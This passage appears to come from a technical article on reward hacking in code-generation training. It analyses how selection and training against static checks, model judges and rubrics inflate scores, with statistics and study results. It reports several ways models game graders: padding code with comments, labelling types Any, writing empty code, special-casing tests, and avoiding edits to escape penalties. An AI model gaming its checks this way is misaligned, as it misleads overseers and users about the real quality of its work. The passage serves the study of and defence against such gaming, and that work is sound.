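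Static measures can also supply the reward. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) includes findings from the Python checker Ruff in its reward, and *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tests a reward based on static checks that cover style and complexity.

### How much of a higher score is real?

Suppose a grader's score is the code's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a variance of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 16 random draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top candidate scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 units above average. Because quality and error vary equally, on average only half of that lead, 1.25 units, is quality, and the other half is grader error.

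| Candidates | Average gain in score | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.32 | 1.66 |

Selection is still worth doing here. A perfect grader choosing from 16 candidates would gain 1.77 units of quality, and this one gains 71% of that. In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues described earlier, using a rubric to choose among 16 patches achieved 56% of the possible gain over a random choice, as measured by tests.

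The gain in score is a poor guide to the gain in quality, however, because a noisier grader produces larger gains in score. If the error had three times the variance, the best of 16 would score 3.5 units above average but be only 0.88 units better in quality.

A second grader with independent errors would on average score the winner 1.25 units above the rest, which is the true figure. But if the two graders' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues measured between recent judges, the second grader would on average score the winner 1.95 units above the rest, and so could seem to confirm a gain that is partly false.

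Choosing from more candidates can make code worse in ways the grader doesn't measure. When Kadam picked the best of more than four candidates, warnings from static-analysis tools kept falling, but code from both Gemma 4 models passed fewer of the hidden tests in the HumanEval+ benchmark.

### Why training can do worse than selection

A grader used for selection can only pick from programs the model already writes, but training on the grader's scores changes what the model writes. The model can't learn to exploit random errors in the scores, but if the grader consistently overrates code with a certain feature, the model can learn to add that feature to everything. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore divides a grader's score into true quality, bias and noise. It defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias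 instead of the quality.

Suppose a comment on every step raises a judge's score by 0.5 but makes the code 0.2 units worse. If the judge is choosing among 16 ordinary candidates, perhaps two have such comments, and a better program may well outscore them. But a model trained on the judge's score gets the extra 0.5 every time it adds the comments, so it may end up adding them to every program. The average score then rises by 0.5 while quality falls by 0.2.

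*RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues trained language models against a learned reward model. They found that, beyond a certain point, further optimisation lowered the score from a more trusted "gold" model.

The simplest ways to game static measures are easy to guess. A model can split a function arbitrarily to get under a complexity threshold, as in the erosion example earlier, or change each copy of a block slightly so that a clone detector no longer matches them. It can also satisfy a type checker by labelling every value `Any`, a Python type that allows anything and so gives the reader no information about the value.

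A model trained to satisfy a model judge will probably learn to make its code look thorough. It can explain each line, check for conditions that never occur, and list edge cases in the documentation without handling them. CodeUltraFeedback's prompt for rating readability encourages this by reserving the top mark for code with comprehensive comments or documentation. In one published example, GPT-3.5-Turbo described an answer's code as clear but gave it 2 out of 5 because the comments were minimal. That mark was defensible because the user had asked for an explanation of each stage. But the same scale applied to every readability task, and version 1 of the e-mail function could easily score higher on it than version 2.

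### Do other graders confirm the gains?

Weyssow and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small model that is now long out of date. They first fine-tuned it on about 100,000 answers by GPT-4, then applied DPO to the pairs that GPT-3.5-Turbo had labelled. Two judges rated the results from 1 to 10, both using GPT-4-Turbo's answers as a reference:

| Training | Score from GPT-3.5-Turbo | Score from GPT-4-Turbo |
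|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| DPO only | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 |

Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers added 0.37 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge and 1.12 with GPT-4-Turbo. DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-3.5-Turbo then added 1.25 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge and 0.01 with GPT-4-Turbo. With each judge, the larger gain came from training on output from the judge's own model family.

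The DPO gain may still be real, because GPT-4-Turbo may not be the better judge. Two of the researchers rated 100 answers, and on readability they agreed much more with GPT-3.5-Turbo (kappas of 0.83 and 0.91) than with GPT-4-Turbo (0.48 and 0.43). However, they counted scores within two points of each other as agreement, which is generous on a ten-point scale, and they didn't test whether people preferred the trained model's code. The trained model did solve more programming tasks correctly, so DPO did more than make bad code look better.

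Kadam's experiment on two current open models has better controls. For DPO, both solutions in each pair passed the tests, and the preferred one had fewer warnings from static tools. For reinforcement learning, the reward combined passing tests with having no warnings. These are the results for the larger model, Gemma 4 31B:

| Model and method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Model judge's score (1–5) |
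|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single answer | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Untrained, best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| DPO, best of four | 15.1 | 8.7 | 4.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |

Reinforcement learning removed a third of the issues that remained after best-of-four selection, but the judge's scores hardly changed. On the smaller Gemma model, the judge's score rose by 0.17 with reinforcement learning and fell by 0.08 with DPO. Human raters scored reinforcement learning 0.07 points above untrained best-of-four and DPO 0.02 points above it, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The training clearly improved the measure it targeted, but any improvement people could see was too small for this experiment to detect.

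Most other studies can't answer the question because they measured only the quality they targeted. Kadam reviewed 124 studies that trained models to write better code, and only 15 measured any other quality.

### Training on a rubric

Rubrics should be harder to exploit than a single overall score, because each criterion is specific. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on medical and science questions. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B with one judge, then had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

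With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of rejected credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that was not visible in its training reward.

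GPT-4o-mini would have looked much better in a check before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, it agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly credited only 10.3%. The later percentages cover only new credits, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, a judge that does well on ordinary output can do badly on the output of a model trained against it. A team that validates a slop grader therefore has to revalidate it during training, on code from the model being trained.

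The judge made three kinds of mistakes, in similar proportions. In 36.0% of them, it accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29.4%, it accepted something related but less specific. A judge might make the first kind of mistake with a criterion such as "reuses existing helpers and adds no unnecessary checks" by accepting a program that does only one of the two.

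Using a better judge in training did not fix the flaws in the rubric. Even after training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, strong judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the untrained one when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, because the criteria mostly rewarded including content. A coding rubric that lists things to include but never penalises excess could produce slop in the same way, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test code.

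### Hidden and changing rubrics

Hiding a rubric from the model stops it from copying the wording, but the model can still learn what earns a high score. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the model never saw the rubrics during training but still exploited them.

Changing the rubric has more support. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at every training step, and scores all the answers to a given prompt on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore raises the reward only some of the time. In tests on medical and science questions, removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, improving scores from a stronger judge on unfamiliar benchmarks while the training reward stayed close to its usual level. But if the rubric has no criterion that mentions existing helpers, removing criteria will not add one, and a judge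 biased toward long comments will favor them at every step.

The wording of the criteria matters for the same reason. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents, includes rubric-writing instructions that warn against vague terms such as "thoroughness" unless the rubric defines the concrete evidence that counts. RubricArmor tries to repair faulty rubrics before training, which could fill gaps that random removal leaves.

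### Several unlike graders

RubricArmor also cites work by Coste and colleagues (2024) that combines several reward models to limit over-optimisation. In the best-of-16 example, averaging three graders with independent errors would raise the gain in quality from 1.25 to 1.53 units. If their errors were correlated at 0.56, the gain would be only 1.35 units.

Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that model judges may be too similar for adding another one to help much. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in about seven times as many cases as gpt-oss-120b, but the two models made a nearly identical mix of mistakes. A static measure of the code, or a test that makes a realistic later change to it, would probably add more than another judge.

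Keeping one grader out of the reward is also wise, because a team that trains on every grader it has is left with no independent way to check the result. Kadam could tell that fewer warnings didn't mean visibly better code only because the judges and human raters weren't used in training.

### Tests as a hard requirement

A program that does nothing has no duplicated code and no complexity. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, ran into this in early experiments, when a model that they rewarded only for quality learned to write empty code or nothing but comments. They then compared different rewards on programming problems. Here "clean" means that the type checker MyPy and related checks found no fault:

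| Reward | 0.5B model: passes tests | Clean | Both | 7B model: passes tests | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Static checks only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both combined | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Without tests in the reward, the smallest model nearly stopped solving problems, while the larger one lost little. Training the 7B model only to pass tests also did harm, cutting the share of its programs that passed a security check from 88% to 6% on a set of database tasks.

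The 92.3% is not independent evidence of quality, because the same checks supplied the reward and measured the result. Those checks mainly detect missing or inconsistent types, so version 1 of the e-mail function could pass them with the right annotations and still contain the duplicated rule.

Yao and colleagues average the two rewards, which is weaker than requiring the tests to pass. With equal weights, a clean function that runs but does nothing earns 0.5, the same as a correct function with one type error. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends, where possible, rewarding secondary qualities only in code that runs correctly. PrismaCoder partly does this by giving zero to any program that fails to run.

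Strictly requiring code to pass tests protects only what the tests cover. Kadam cites a benchmark that measures whether models write special cases just to pass the tests, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. Such code meets the requirement but is hard to maintain. Once all the candidates pass, the slop grader's score alone determines which one training favours, so all the weaknesses described above still apply.

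### Checking with people

Sebastian points out that training may need scores for a huge number of programs, too many for people to judge. People can still check samples. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied the static-analysis tool CodeQL.

Models can also be trained on what users do. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes updating the company's coding model from live use, in cycles of about five hours. In a test with users, the model's edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. User behavior is a more independent standard than a model judge, but users may keep sloppy code because it works or because they never read it.

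According to AI Beat's *The Agent Learns to Dodge* (2026), Cursor's model also exploited a penalty for unwanted edits. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it never wrote. Edits fell sharply, which Cursor noticed through monitoring, and it changed the reward. A slop penalty could have the same effect, because a model can most reliably avoid writing slop by writing less code, even when the user needs that code.

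An occasional audit will catch a failure of that size more easily than a slow drift, because smaller changes take more ratings to detect. Halving the margin of error in Kadam's human ratings would take about four times as many rated programs. Auditors can improve their chances by including the programs the grader scored highest, where its errors accumulate, and comparing them blind with the earlier model's answers to the same requests. They also need to audit more than once during training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge run on medical questions, an audit at step 200 would have shown the model still improving, and only a later audit could have shown that it was time to return to an earlier version.
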